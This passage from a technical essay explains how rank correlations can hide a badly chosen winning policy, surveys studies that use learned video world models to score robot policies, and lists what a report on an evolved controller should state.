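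### Why a good rank correlation can hide a bad winner

True scores for several policies allow the designer to check how well the model ranks them. The usual measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank on the model and its true rank. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here is a case with five policies:

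| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True rank | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so $\rho=1-72/120=0.4$. Without policy A, the correlation is 1, because the model ranks the other four in the right order. The only misplaced policy is therefore the one that the search returns. Swapping D and E by mistake would have done no harm, because the search would return neither.

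With more policies, the correlation can hide such an error almost completely. If the model's favourite is truly the worst of $n$ policies and all the others are in the right order, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

For a thousand policies this is 0.994, although the search has picked the worst one.

Robotics researchers often also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest difference in true success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. A perfect ranking scores zero. If the true success rates of the thousand policies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the MMRV is about 0.5, which exposes the error. A more direct test is to run the model's top-ranked policy on the real system alongside a few lower-ranked ones.

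The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. If the errors are independent of true fitness, the ordinary correlation between model score and true score is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true fitness and $s$ the spread of the errors. With $s=1$, the correlation is 0.89 for a varied population with $\sigma=2$, but only 0.20 for a group of similar finalists with $\sigma=0.2$. The same model can therefore be good at separating beginners from experts and poor at choosing between experts.

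### Learned video models as judges of robot policies

Testing robot policies is slow enough that several groups now score them inside learned *world models*, which in this field usually generate video. The published version of *WorldGym* claims a high correlation with success on real robots, and a third-party summary of *WorldGym* gives it as 0.78. Higher figures come from *RoboScape* (2025), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*. At Google DeepMind, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked a video model against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In the table, $r$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and actual success rates:

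| Study | What it compared | Standard of truth | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under different changes to the scene | Real robot | $r=0.86$, MMRV 0.06 |
| *RoboScape* | Versions of one policy saved during training | Another simulator | $r=0.953$ |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 runs each | Real robots | $r=0.983$, MMRV 0.002 |
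| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation* | Eight policies, 4,188 simulated runs | Leaderboard of real-robot results | $r=0.989$, $\rho=0.970$ |

Choromanski and colleagues also report that their model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy but predicted success rates that were too low. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) had the opposite error and made the tasks too easy. That study compared three policies, with five real runs of each policy on each task. A random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six, so a correct ranking of so few is weak evidence.

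The automatic judge that scores the generated videos can add its own errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested such a judge on 24 successful and 24 failed runs of a real robot. The judge counted six of the failures as successes and made no other mistakes. At that rate, a policy that succeeds in 20 percent of its runs would score about 40 percent. A search that used this judge could also favour policies whose failures look like successes.

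Realistic video is not enough either. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) joined 324,000 short segments into longer simulated runs and had people rate whether these ended the same way as the real ones. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get worse ratings (correlation −0.45). A model can keep the background perfectly steady by ignoring the robot's actions and showing a still picture. Several models began with plausible video but drifted badly within 40 seconds, while the runs of Choromanski and colleagues lasted only eight seconds.

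None of the high correlations in the table shows how accurately a model would evaluate policies that evolved inside it. Choromanski and colleagues' policies had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, and the six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* came from a public leaderboard. In that second study, the model received each run's actions as a list fixed in advance, so the policy could not react to the predicted images or exploit them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw. Wang and colleagues call optimising a policy inside the model the most stringent test of the model's reliability. Kieto's policies trained this way, and during one collapse no quantity measured inside the model correlated more strongly than 0.37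 with real wins.

These models may be more dependable for finding failures than for choosing the best policy. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into their scenes to see what a policy would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and left a pair of scissors inside a laptop when told to close it. The researchers reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. A false success is the more serious error because it can put a dangerous policy into use, whereas a false alarm leads only to one such test.

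### What to report

A report on an evolved controller should give readers enough information to judge how much selection may have inflated its score:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Its type and version, known missing effects, and any rules written by hand |
| Data | The number of transitions, which controllers produced them, and whether the held-out model shares any of them |
| Policies scored | Every evaluation, including those in abandoned searches |
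| Model fitness | The winner's score on the model used in the search and on the held-out model |
| True fitness | The score on the real system, with the same reward and start states, an interval for chance and the existing controller's score |
| Real trials | Separate numbers for building the model, choosing the policy and testing the winner |

Kieto's account includes most of this. It reports that the final policy won 421 of 600 untouched games, with a 95 percent interval of 66.4 to 73.7 percent. It also discloses that this policy was the best of 13 tried on the untouched games, that the model contained hand-written rules, and how many real games the project used.

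If the winning policy was tested only in another simulation, as Hein and Labisch's reactor equation was, the report should say so under true fitness and enter zero for real trials. For the reactor equation, the number of policies scored would be about 50,000, not counting the extra copies tried during mutation.
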